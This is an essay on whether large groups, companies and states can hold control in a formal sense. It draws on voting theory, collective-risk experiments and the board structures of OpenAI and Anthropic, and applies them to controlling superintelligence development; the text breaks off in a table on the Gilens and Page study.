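*Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (Ingham 2016) describes an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will. The autocrat knows little about monetary policy and has no opinion on most of the bank's decisions. He still controls them, because the banker wants to keep the job and would adopt any policy the autocrat came to favour. In general, a holder *H* controls the choice from a set of options *X* if, for every *x* in *X*, *x* would happen if *H* wanted it. *H* need not want anything at the moment, just as a rider can control a horse while letting it wander.

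Ingham's formal theory of popular control applies a similar idea to majorities. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016) defines a sense in which majorities can have control even when there is no Condorcet winner. It also presents a game-theoretic model in which they have such control even over a government that only redistributes. *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019) argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

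The war example suggests how this can be true, though it sounds contradictory. Suppose the government would adopt any option that two of the three groups both wanted most. Any two groups together then have control. For example, the government would end the war if the doves and centrists both came to want that most. These majorities could never give the government conflicting orders, because any two of them have members in common, and nobody can have both ending the war and escalating it as their first choice.

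Ingham's account shows that a people can have control without a single will, which Riker's argument seemed to rule out. But this control can be rather weak. In the example, no two groups currently share a first choice, so the government may do as it pleases, and a majority will dislike the result. In Chin and colleagues' terms, these majorities could reach a goal if they had one, but Ingham's account doesn't explain how they would set one. Ingham also accepts that manipulation may partly shape people's opinions. He adds that popular control amounts to popular rule only if no person or group has dominating control over public opinion, and thinks that competition among elites normally prevents such control.

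If a majority of the world's people wanted most of all for AI companies to stop building a superintelligence, whether the companies stopped would probably depend on where those people lived. A majority that included most Americans and most Chinese might well succeed, but one that included hardly any of either might achieve nothing. For humanity to have control in Ingham's sense, the outcome should depend less on which people make up the majority.

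### Members who vote strategically

So far the board members have voted for what they believe. But suppose the board decides the premises first, and Bruno cares mainly about preventing the release. He believes the system is safe, but if he says so, the company will get its permission. So he votes that it is unsafe. Chen, who has the same priority, votes that society isn't ready. The board then forbids the release, as most members want, but it also records that the system is unsafe and that society isn't ready, although most members believe the opposite on both points.

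*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) uses cases like this to argue against List and Pettit's theory of group agents. List and Pettit hold that a group has a mind of its own partly because what it thinks depends on its procedure for removing contradictions as well as on its members' views. Moen replies that strategic members will remove the contradictions themselves, leaving none for the procedure to remove. In Moen's example, a committee decides whether to give a young academic a permanent post. If the members care most about the outcome, they get the same result whether the committee decides the premises first, decides the conclusion first or looks for the nearest consistent position. If they care most about the reasons, they get a different result, but it is again the same under all three procedures. Moen concludes that the members' priorities explain what the committee does, and that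 the idea of a group mind adds nothing to the explanation.

Strategic voting can also make a group believe things that none of its members believe. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Two of them oppose cutting emissions for other reasons, so they vote against the scientific claim to leave the party with no grounds for supporting cuts. The party then officially denies something all its members know to be true. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, had already argued that this undermines List and Pettit's position on its own terms. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has mostly true beliefs and acts rationally on them. Someone who assumed this about the party would wrongly predict that it accepts that greenhouse gases warm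 the planet.

No voting rule removes the problem without creating another. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a vote has at least three possible outcomes, every rule except a dictatorship sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by voting insincerely. Franz Dietrich and List extended this to connected judgments. They found that a rule is safe from manipulation only if it decides each question separately and never rejects a proposition because more people support it. On closely connected questions, any such rule except a dictatorship risks contradictions or deadlock. A group like the board can avoid both by deciding the premises first, but its decisions then become easier to manipulate.

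List and Pettit suggest choosing a procedure that suits what members care about, or encouraging a culture in which people approve of honest voting. Moen answers that under the first remedy the members' priorities still determine what the group decides, and that the second works only if members know one another's real opinions and disapprove of lies that get most of them what they want. Neither is easy to arrange in a small committee, and both would be harder to arrange across the world.

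Moen's argument is strong against the claim that procedures make groups independent of their members, though it proves less than its title implies. It assumes that members know how the others will vote and care much more about some questions than about others. The choice of procedure may also make a difference. Suppose the board decides the conclusion first, and Bruno cares most about the reasons. Moen would expect him to vote for the release to get the board to call the system safe. But the board would then have to say that society is ready, which Bruno denies. He might do better by voting honestly if the board's rule were to give up readiness before safety.

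Strategic voting weakens a group's control mainly by making its information less accurate. Bruno and Chen still get the decision they want, but control also requires finding out what is happening. The board's records now contain a false finding about safety, which may mislead it when the next system arrives. In a worldwide referendum, a single voter would have little reason to vote strategically, since one vote would almost never change the result. Governments voting on behalf of whole countries would have much more reason to do so.

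### What the theorems exclude and permit

No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to questions connected like the board's if it accepts any consistent views people hold, counts everyone equally, and decides each question separately by the same rule. With three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet Arrow's conditions or make strategic voting pointless in every case. These limits also apply to any world-scale procedure.

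These limits are no tighter for eight billion people than for three. A larger population matters only because its views are probably more varied and therefore less likely to align in a way that avoids contradictions. The theorems also concern what a procedure can guarantee, so a rule that could produce a contradiction may never do so in practice if the votes that would cause it don't come up.

A single question with two possible answers raises no logical difficulty. In a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, List and Pettit cite Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority voting is the only rule for such a choice that meets a set of attractive minimal conditions, including equal weight for every vote. Logic therefore does not prevent humanity from deciding by majority vote whether to ban the development of superintelligence for ten years. The theorems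 do not cover whether anyone could organise the vote or make laboratories obey the result.

The theorems also allow a procedure for connected questions if it gives up one of the conditions. It could decide premises first, require large majorities, or let a smaller body resolve conflicts. Most states have made such choices in a constitution, where citizens can find out what they are. Humanity would have to make them before it could use the procedure, and people who expected to lose under one rule would have reason to hold out for another. If humanity then decided a series of questions over several decades, somebody would need the authority to say which earlier decision gives way when two conflict. Whoever had that authority would have much of the control over humanity's future.

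## Simulations and laboratory games that compare decision rules

Researchers use computer simulations and games played for real money to study how a particular group will behave under a particular rule, which the theorems on voting do not predict. In both, they can change the rule while keeping the problem the same.

### Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if someone who treats it as a single rational agent with a goal can correctly predict what it will do. This criterion considers only the group's behaviour, whereas most philosophical criteria concern what goes on inside a group, such as its procedures or its members' intentions. Dennett's account of agency, on which List and Pettit rely, is similar, but Jørgensen and colleagues turn the idea into a quantitative test.

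The test compares two models of the same group. The detailed model includes each member's preferences and the rule that combines their choices. The simple model represents the group as a single agent with one set of preferences. The researchers then change something, for example by taxing some members, and check whether the simple model still predicts the result. These interventions are essential because one can always invent a goal that fits a single observed outcome. If the simple model's predictions are nearly right, the group is an agent to a high degree.

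People apply this test informally to companies. Someone who knows nothing about the dispatchers at a delivery company can still guess that the company will combine some of its rounds if fuel becomes expensive.

A stone passes the test trivially because it behaves just like an agent that doesn't care what happens, but nobody learns anything by describing it that way. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members responds to anything.

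People can share a goal without being a collective agent. In one example, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1. But if both players are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there even though they want the same thing. They would act as one agent if each chose assuming the other would adapt. Similarly, nearly everyone alive could want the same outcome and remain stuck with a worse one.

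### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues applied their test to 1,000 simulated citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 people and the largest with 412. Each citizen benefits from pollution in their own country, up to a point, and suffers from the total pollution of all five. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. They then make pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and find the new equilibrium.

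The researchers wanted to know whether they could ignore the citizens and treat each country as a single agent. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, then tested it on 500 new interventions. They compared it with a baseline that ignored the interventions and always predicted the original pollution levels.

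The study compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report how much they would gain or lose from pollution, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. Citizens whose reports change the result pay for the loss this causes to others, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Under median voting, each citizen proposes a level and the country adopts the one in the middle. Under the random dictator rule, the country draws one citizen by lot and follows that person's preferences.

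| Rule | Average error when each country is treated as one agent | Average error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was bound to be good because the sum of the citizens' preferences has the same mathematical form as one citizen's preferences, so a country under this rule is exactly one agent. The remaining error comes from the neural network. The median result is more informative because nothing in the median rule ensures that a country will behave as if it had preferences of this form. However, the citizens vote on a single quantity, so the median is a Condorcet winner, and one should not expect the same of a question with several dimensions.

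The random dictator rule fails the test because a country's response to a tax depends on who is drawn as dictator. A country with one permanent dictator would pass perfectly, because its preferences would be the dictator's. A high score therefore indicates that a country acts as one agent, but not that its citizens control it.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and a proof of concept. They chose the parameters by hand, gave everyone preferences of the same simple form, and assumed that everyone responds perfectly to everyone else. The baseline is easy to beat, since anyone who ignores a tax will predict badly whenever the tax has an effect. They tested whether each country was an agent, but not whether the five countries together were one.

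### Five agents that share an atmosphere

Their formula for a country's preferences makes it easy to work out what happens to the five countries together. A country's payoff is

*U* = *A·q* − *B·q*² − *D·Q*²

where *q* is its own pollution and *Q* is the total for all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes this benefit shrink as pollution grows, and the third is the damage from everyone's pollution. Suppose the five countries are identical, with *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1.

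If each country decides alone, it pollutes until polluting more would no longer benefit it, which happens when 10 − 2*q* − 2*Q* = 0. Since *Q* = 5*q*, each country pollutes 10/12, or about 0.83, and the total is about 4.17. Each then gets 8.33 − 0.69 − 17.36 = −9.72, which is worse than the zero each would get if none of them polluted.

If the five countries decide jointly, they count the damage that each unit of pollution does to all of them. The condition becomes 10 − 2*q* − 10*Q* = 0, so each country pollutes 10/52, or about 0.19. The total is about 0.96, and each country's payoff is also about 0.96.

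| | Pollution per country | Total pollution | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country decides alone | 0.83 | 4.17 | −9.72 |
| All five decide jointly | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One country breaks a joint decision | 2.12 for that country, 0.19 for the others | 2.88 | 8.36 for that country, −6.43 for the others |

Each of these countries is a perfect agent that has a clear goal and responds to its circumstances in the best possible way. But without a joint decision, the five together do not behave like an agent that cares about their interests, because such an agent would never choose −9.72 for everyone when it could choose 0.96. A joint decision also has to bind them, because a country that breaks it gains a great deal and leaves the others worse off, as the last row shows.

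One could still describe the five countries as a single agent with a stranger goal. When they decide separately, they pollute exactly as much as an agent that added up the benefits to all five but subtracted the damage only once, although all five suffer it. Attributing this goal to the world would even correctly predict how it responded to a tax in one country, so a purely behavioural test can't rule out that this world is an agent. But no country has this goal, every country would be better off if the world pursued a different one, and nobody can replace it. The world has no control in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable here, because it cannot set or change its goal.

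### Groups that must reach a shared target

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game, now called the collective-risk dilemma, that tests whether real people can avoid a shared loss. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they privately choose whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they keep whatever money they have left. Otherwise they lose it with a set probability, which represents the risk of dangerous climate change.

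An equal share of the target is €20 per player. If the risk of loss is 90 per cent, players who give nothing can expect to keep only €4 on average when the group fails, so it is much better for everyone to pay €20 and keep the other €20. If the risk is 10 per cent, they can expect to keep €36, and the group does better by not trying. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two options are equally good at a risk of 50 per cent. Even above that level, giving nothing remains an equilibrium unless the loss is certain, because a player whose partners give nothing cannot reach the target alone. In experiments with people, according to the same paper, groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

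How a group starts can also matter. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players give the maximum for the first three rounds and three others give nothing. This left the second three richer, but they kept giving much less even once they were free to choose. Groups did far better when players could announce how much they intended to give by the end of the game. These pledges were not binding, but they let the rich players show they were willing to make up for their earlier advantage.

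Huynh and colleagues had five commercial language models play the game instead of people, over 3,950 games. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models gave roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave money when there was no risk, so giving could only cost them. Several models correctly answered separate questions about which choice would pay better, but hardly changed what they gave. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only one gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

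A group that always reaches €120, even when there is nothing to prevent, is following a habit that happens to suit some situations, although it seems to be in control. By Jørgensen and colleagues' test, it would hardly count as an agent pursuing its members' payoffs, because it does not respond when the stakes change. The habit was also fragile. When different models played together, one player that gave too little in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail.

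### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's players knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know it. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In some groups, every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In others, a spinning wheel set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 after the students had chosen. Some groups also didn't know how large the loss would be, but this made little difference.

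Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. None of the 20 uninformed groups succeeded. For 16 of them the loss was certain, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 per cent.

The incentives explain much of this. If the threshold is 150 and the nine others buy 15 chips each, the tenth student can prevent a loss of €15 by spending €6. If the threshold is uncertain, each chip from the hundredth to the two hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip pays another €0.05, so a student who spends €1 on an expensive chip gets back €0.20. The ten members together get back €2, so the group should buy all 200 chips, but each member would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

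Before buying chips, the students each proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed a higher target, 166 chips on average, and pledged about 158, but bought only 77. These groups could easily announce a suitable goal but had no way to make their members act on it.

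A little uncertainty about the threshold is enough to cause this problem. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, 40 per cent of groups avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether people could recover if they received better information late. In their study, 240 people in Australia played Milinski's ten-round game and would lose 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132.

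The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 per cent when groups knew the threshold and 42 per cent when they did not. The vaguer warning did not help, and although the more precise one raised the chance to 61 per cent, this could be due to luck because there were only ten groups in each condition. Uncertainty did less harm than in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, perhaps partly because every dollar now reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips had not affected it.

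Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132, or $22 per player, needed to make themselves completely safe. Most groups aimed for about $120 even though this left a 50 per cent chance of disaster, so uncertainty affected the goals they set as well as how well they kept to them. People who want to halt AI development before AI becomes uncontrollable would face the same difficulty, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system can be before that happens.

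### Votes that bind everyone

The groups in these games could talk or make pledges, but they could not make decisions that bound their members. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) compared individual choice with a binding vote. Their game was also harder, because the people who had to make the sacrifice would not benefit from it.

Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise, later generations get nothing. After each generation, there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow. A selfish player would take 20 units, since nobody in a later generation can reward or punish them.

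When players chose individually, 68 per cent took a fair share of ten units or fewer. But a single player could still exhaust the pool by taking eleven units when the other four took ten each. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still intact. Two were left for the third generation and none for the fourth.

In another 20 games, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median amount. Every pool survived in every generation. The vote allowed three moderate players to overrule two greedy ones. It also reassured people who were willing to take less but feared that others would exploit them. The share of players who chose ten units or fewer rose to 88 per cent. Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers lowered the fair share to eight units or six, though each reduction lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15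 percentage points.

Hauser and colleagues then let three of the five players vote and bound only those three by the result, while the other two took what they liked. This removed most of the benefit of voting. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived for 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three players. Hauser and colleagues compare the three-player vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that was only partly binding.

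*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) combined voting with an uncertain threshold. A generation could safely take 40 units, but some groups knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. To separate the two effects of voting, the researchers treated the choices of people who had not voted as votes and calculated what would have happened. The table gives the share of simulated generations that left the pool intact.

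| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices counted as votes | 33% | 56% |
| Actual votes | 90% | 78% |

When the limit was known, voting helped mainly because people chose differently when they knew the result would bind everyone. More of the improvement came from the voting rule itself when the limit was uncertain, because the rule stopped a few extreme choices from deciding the outcome.

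Binding votes worked even though the groups didn't know the limit, which is encouraging because non-binding pledges had failed badly in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But the games differ in other ways, and the real limit was always 40, in the middle of the range, so a group that took 40 units counted as a success even though it had risked the next generation's pool.

Other institutions did less well in similar games. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish one another and found that this only partly preserved the resource. Balmford and colleagues, citing a 2016 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, note that democracy can even reduce cooperation when voters elect representatives to decide for them. In an earlier conference paper, *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change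 game*, Milinski (2015) described a game that is closer to world politics than a direct vote among five people. Groups of 18 people, divided into six "countries" of three, had to reach a common target. Extortionate players, who profit by getting others to make up for what they don't give, came to dominate.

### From five players to eight billion

Median voting becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that most people are willing to take less. Suppose 68 per cent of people would vote to take ten units and the rest would vote to take twenty. A random group of five has a majority for ten about 81 per cent of the time, while a random group of a thousand almost always has one. Voting also becomes more useful as the group grows, because people in a large group who chose individually would take 13.2 units each on average and exhaust the pool every time. If only 45 per cent of people were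 willing to take ten, a worldwide vote would reliably exhaust the pool.

Enforcement is much harder to scale up. In Hauser's experiment the software gave everyone the median amount, so no player could disobey, and nobody had to persuade the players to accept the rule. A worldwide vote would need some way to win acceptance and make participants comply. The partial votes suggest that it might achieve little otherwise, especially when one participant can cause the disaster. A vote that bound every laboratory but one would not prevent a dangerous superintelligence if that laboratory could build it alone.

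The players also faced an unusually simple decision. They voted once on a single number, so their votes could not contradict one another, and nobody could gain much by controlling the agenda. They began with equal resources and received the same trustworthy account of the rules. Governments negotiating over AI would disagree about the risks, want different things and have very unequal power. Cultural differences may be less of an obstacle. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on people determined to contribute nothing.

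The stakes were also small. Balmford's players could earn at most a dollar on top of their participation fee. People might be more careful with the future of humanity than with a few cents for a stranger, or they might be less generous when a sacrifice would mean losing their livelihood.

Hauser and colleagues also looked outside the laboratory and found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones tended to have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and several other differences. This correlation fits their experiment but cannot show that voting caused the policies. It also concerns decisions within states, which already have courts, tax offices and police to enforce what voters or their representatives decide.

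A binding vote also binds only the people who take part in it. In Balmford's longest game with voting, nine generations in a row kept within the limit, and then the tenth voted to take too much. Each generation controlled the pool during its own turn but could not make sure that the next would preserve it. The researchers decided what the question was, who could vote and how the software would carry out the result, whereas humanity would have to settle all of this for itself.

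## Companies and states as holders of control

In the laboratory games, software put the result of every vote into effect. Companies and states carry out their decisions through payrolls, contracts, courts and police, and can still be acting on a decision years after making it. If any large group can hold control in Chin and colleagues' sense, companies and states can. But a company or state may control something that its staff, owners or citizens do not, and people outside it usually have even less say.

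### Companies as artificial agents

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares companies with AI systems. A company and a sufficiently autonomous AI system can both meet his and Pettit's conditions for agency, although neither is human. List suggests treating group agents as a special case of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware. A company gathers information from many sources, combines it into a view of its own and revises that view when circumstances change, much as a program might.

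If a company is an agent in its own right, its actions are not automatically its members' actions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had very poor safety procedures, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, as he and Pettit would with Facebook. Its members share the responsibility only if they designed the organisation, authorised its decisions, as directors and owners do, or knowingly carried those decisions out. A ticket seller helped the company to operate but did none of these things, and so does not share the responsibility.

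Companies depend on people in a way that AI systems may not, which limits the comparison between them on questions of control. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, and its views depend on theirs. People usually build an AI system, but once it is running it may need little or no human input.

List distinguishes a company from the people in it, but some of those people may still control it. The passenger in Ingham's taxi controls where it goes without driving, and the sole owner of a small firm can often control it in the same way. Finding out who controls a company requires asking who can set its highest goals, who can get the company to pursue them, and who can reverse them. OpenAI and Anthropic are useful test cases because both have made the benefit of humanity part of their official purpose.

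### OpenAI's board in 2023 and after

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Microsoft invested about $13 billion but got no vote on the board. Formally, six directors could set OpenAI's goals, and they owed loyalty to the mission rather than to investors.

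On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed in principle to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. A law firm later reviewed these events and concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

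OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to decide who ran the company but could not make their decision last. Their goal of having the company develop AI under a different chief executive was coherent, but they needed the staff to achieve it, and most of the staff were about to leave.

The staff did not control OpenAI either. Their letter was a successful joint action of the kind that Frank Lovett and Pettit describe, because employees could see how many others had signed and the plan was obvious. But they had no procedure for deciding what OpenAI should do next, so they could block one decision without setting the company's direction. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale, which makes the letter poor evidence of what would have been best for humanity. Humanity, the mission's intended beneficiary, had no part in either decision.

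When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit kept control of the business, according to the company's announcement *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, while employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

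The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated further conditions. According to the Delaware attorney general's *Statement of No Objection* (2025), directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

These conditions make the legal position clearer than it was in 2023. But when the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using its power to remove company directors would mostly have meant its directors removing themselves. The Foundation would also need the staff to stay if it made a decision they strongly opposed. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are a more independent check. Voters elect both, but the two states contain only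 about 0.5 per cent of the world's people.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic says it wanted trustees with no financial interest in the company so that they could balance the public's interests with those of shareholders (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

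Anthropic disclosed much more about this arrangement when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended a week later, divides ownership and voting power among five classes of shares that would exist after the sale.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
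| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

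Ordinary investors would therefore have very little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes a warning from the filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The founders would keep their majority even if the company issued more shares, and even after giving away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do.

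The Trust and the founders would together choose the whole board, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust would have no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees would not decide when to release a model or what Claude should refuse to do. They can advise the company, but they influence such decisions mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the executives. For example, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

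The Trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, when the Trust could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Dario Amodei decides ties as chief executive, so he would have won if the Trust's three directors had all voted against the other three.

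It is less clear who could overrule the Trust. loops found nothing in the company's charter at the time that would let shareholders do so without the Trust's consent, but presumed that the trust agreement, which is not public, lets a large majority of them dissolve the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can also block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If that is right, insiders could override the independent trustees even when the trustees' independence matters most.

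The founders' company holds the single Class F share, so they also need a way to decide as a group. If most of them cannot agree how to vote it, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. It disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain members of their company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which would make it harder for a newcomer to take over the board quickly. These rules give Anthropic a way to keep making decisions when its current decision-makers disagree or leave, which humanity lacks.

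Anthropic might still face OpenAI's problem. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the staff could threaten to follow him out. That threat works only as long as the company needs its staff. In Mowshowitz's interpretation of the filing, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, is the core of Anthropic's business plan. If AI did most of the company's work, the staff could no longer stop the company just by leaving. The board might then find it easier to enforce its decisions on the staff, but it would depend on AI systems to carry them out.

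Neither the Trust's name nor the company's purpose gives humanity any control. A trust fund may exist entirely for a child's benefit, but the trustees decide how to invest the money. When the child grows up, she can often sue trustees who have misused it. Humanity cannot sue here, because Delaware law lets only sufficiently large shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its duty to balance different interests. The Trust's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October there were four, including a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may represent humanity's interests well, but humanity did not choose them and cannot replace them.

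### Whether citizens are part of the state

States are the clearest examples of very large group agents. A constitution determines which votes become law, courts resolve conflicts between laws, and officials carry them out. States therefore have a decision structure in Peter French's sense, and it can survive a complete change of personnel. France, for example, remains bound by its treaties and debts when its president leaves office. List notes that international relations scholars often model states as rational players, as they did the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

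It is less obvious who belongs to these agents. When a state wages war, its citizens may be waging it too, or they may only live under the state that does. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *We the People*, ask whether a liberal democratic state is identical to its polity, an organised structure of voters, legislature, executive and courts. They count as voters everyone who is eligible to vote and has basic civil liberties, which often excludes children and prisoners. If the state is the polity, each voter is a partial author of its wars, though this alone does not make her guilty, because she may have an excuse.

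The two philosophers disagree about whether the polity is usually the state, so they set out both cases. They compare the polity with an academic reading group, whose members together decide which books to consider and then choose among them. A state's voters seldom set the options or choose among them directly. Over the years, however, movements such as the Tea Party can put new options before the legislature. One could regard such a movement as part of the polity, changing the state from within, or as a separate group pushing the state from outside.

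Voters might also have what Pettit calls editorial control. A newspaper editor rarely rewrites an article, but journalists write with the editor in mind. Similarly, officials may drop a plan because they expect voters to revolt. The sceptical author replies that this control is too indirect and depends on officials' often mistaken beliefs about what voters want. If officials ignore majority support for a policy, it is hard to see why the voters should count as part of the agent that decided.

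People can influence a decision without getting their way. If two friends discuss where to have lunch and go to the place one of them prefers, the other still had some influence, as long as a good argument from her would have changed the decision. Collins and Lawford-Smith think a minority can influence a state in this sense even if it always loses. But a minority whose arguments nobody would listen to lacks this influence, and the more such minorities a country has, the weaker the case that its state is the whole polity.

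They agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officeholders have and how far citizens exchange reasons rather than just adding up votes, and that Switzerland qualifies. Its 6.2 million voters can vote in referendums or elections every three months and deal directly with officials in 26 cantons and some 2,300 communes. A study of the citizens' assembly in the canton of Glarus found that one very good speech could substantially improve the chances of a challenge to the authorities.

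Someone can be part of a state without controlling it. The privates who liberated France, for example, belonged to an army but did not control where it fought. Voters might also control a government from outside, as in Pettit's account. But the two factors also matter for control. If officials can do whatever they like, voters do not control the state, whether or not they are part of it.

Collins and Lawford-Smith also consider whether a goal that everyone shares could make a polity one agent. Nearly all citizens want their country not to be annihilated, but this goal plays little part in what they normally do. By the same reasoning, they point out, the wish that the Earth not be annihilated would make humanity a single agent, which it plainly is not.

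### Whether policy follows public opinion

Political scientists have tried to measure officials' discretion by comparing what people want with what governments do. The best-known American study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated support among people with average incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also measured which side the main interest groups took.

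The table gives the estimated effect of each group's preferences on whether the government adopted a policy. Gilens and Page scaled each measure of preferences from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.5 means that moving from the least to the most support raised the estimated chance of adoption by about 50 percentage points.

| Whose preferences | Effect when considered alone | Effect when all three are considered together |
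|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
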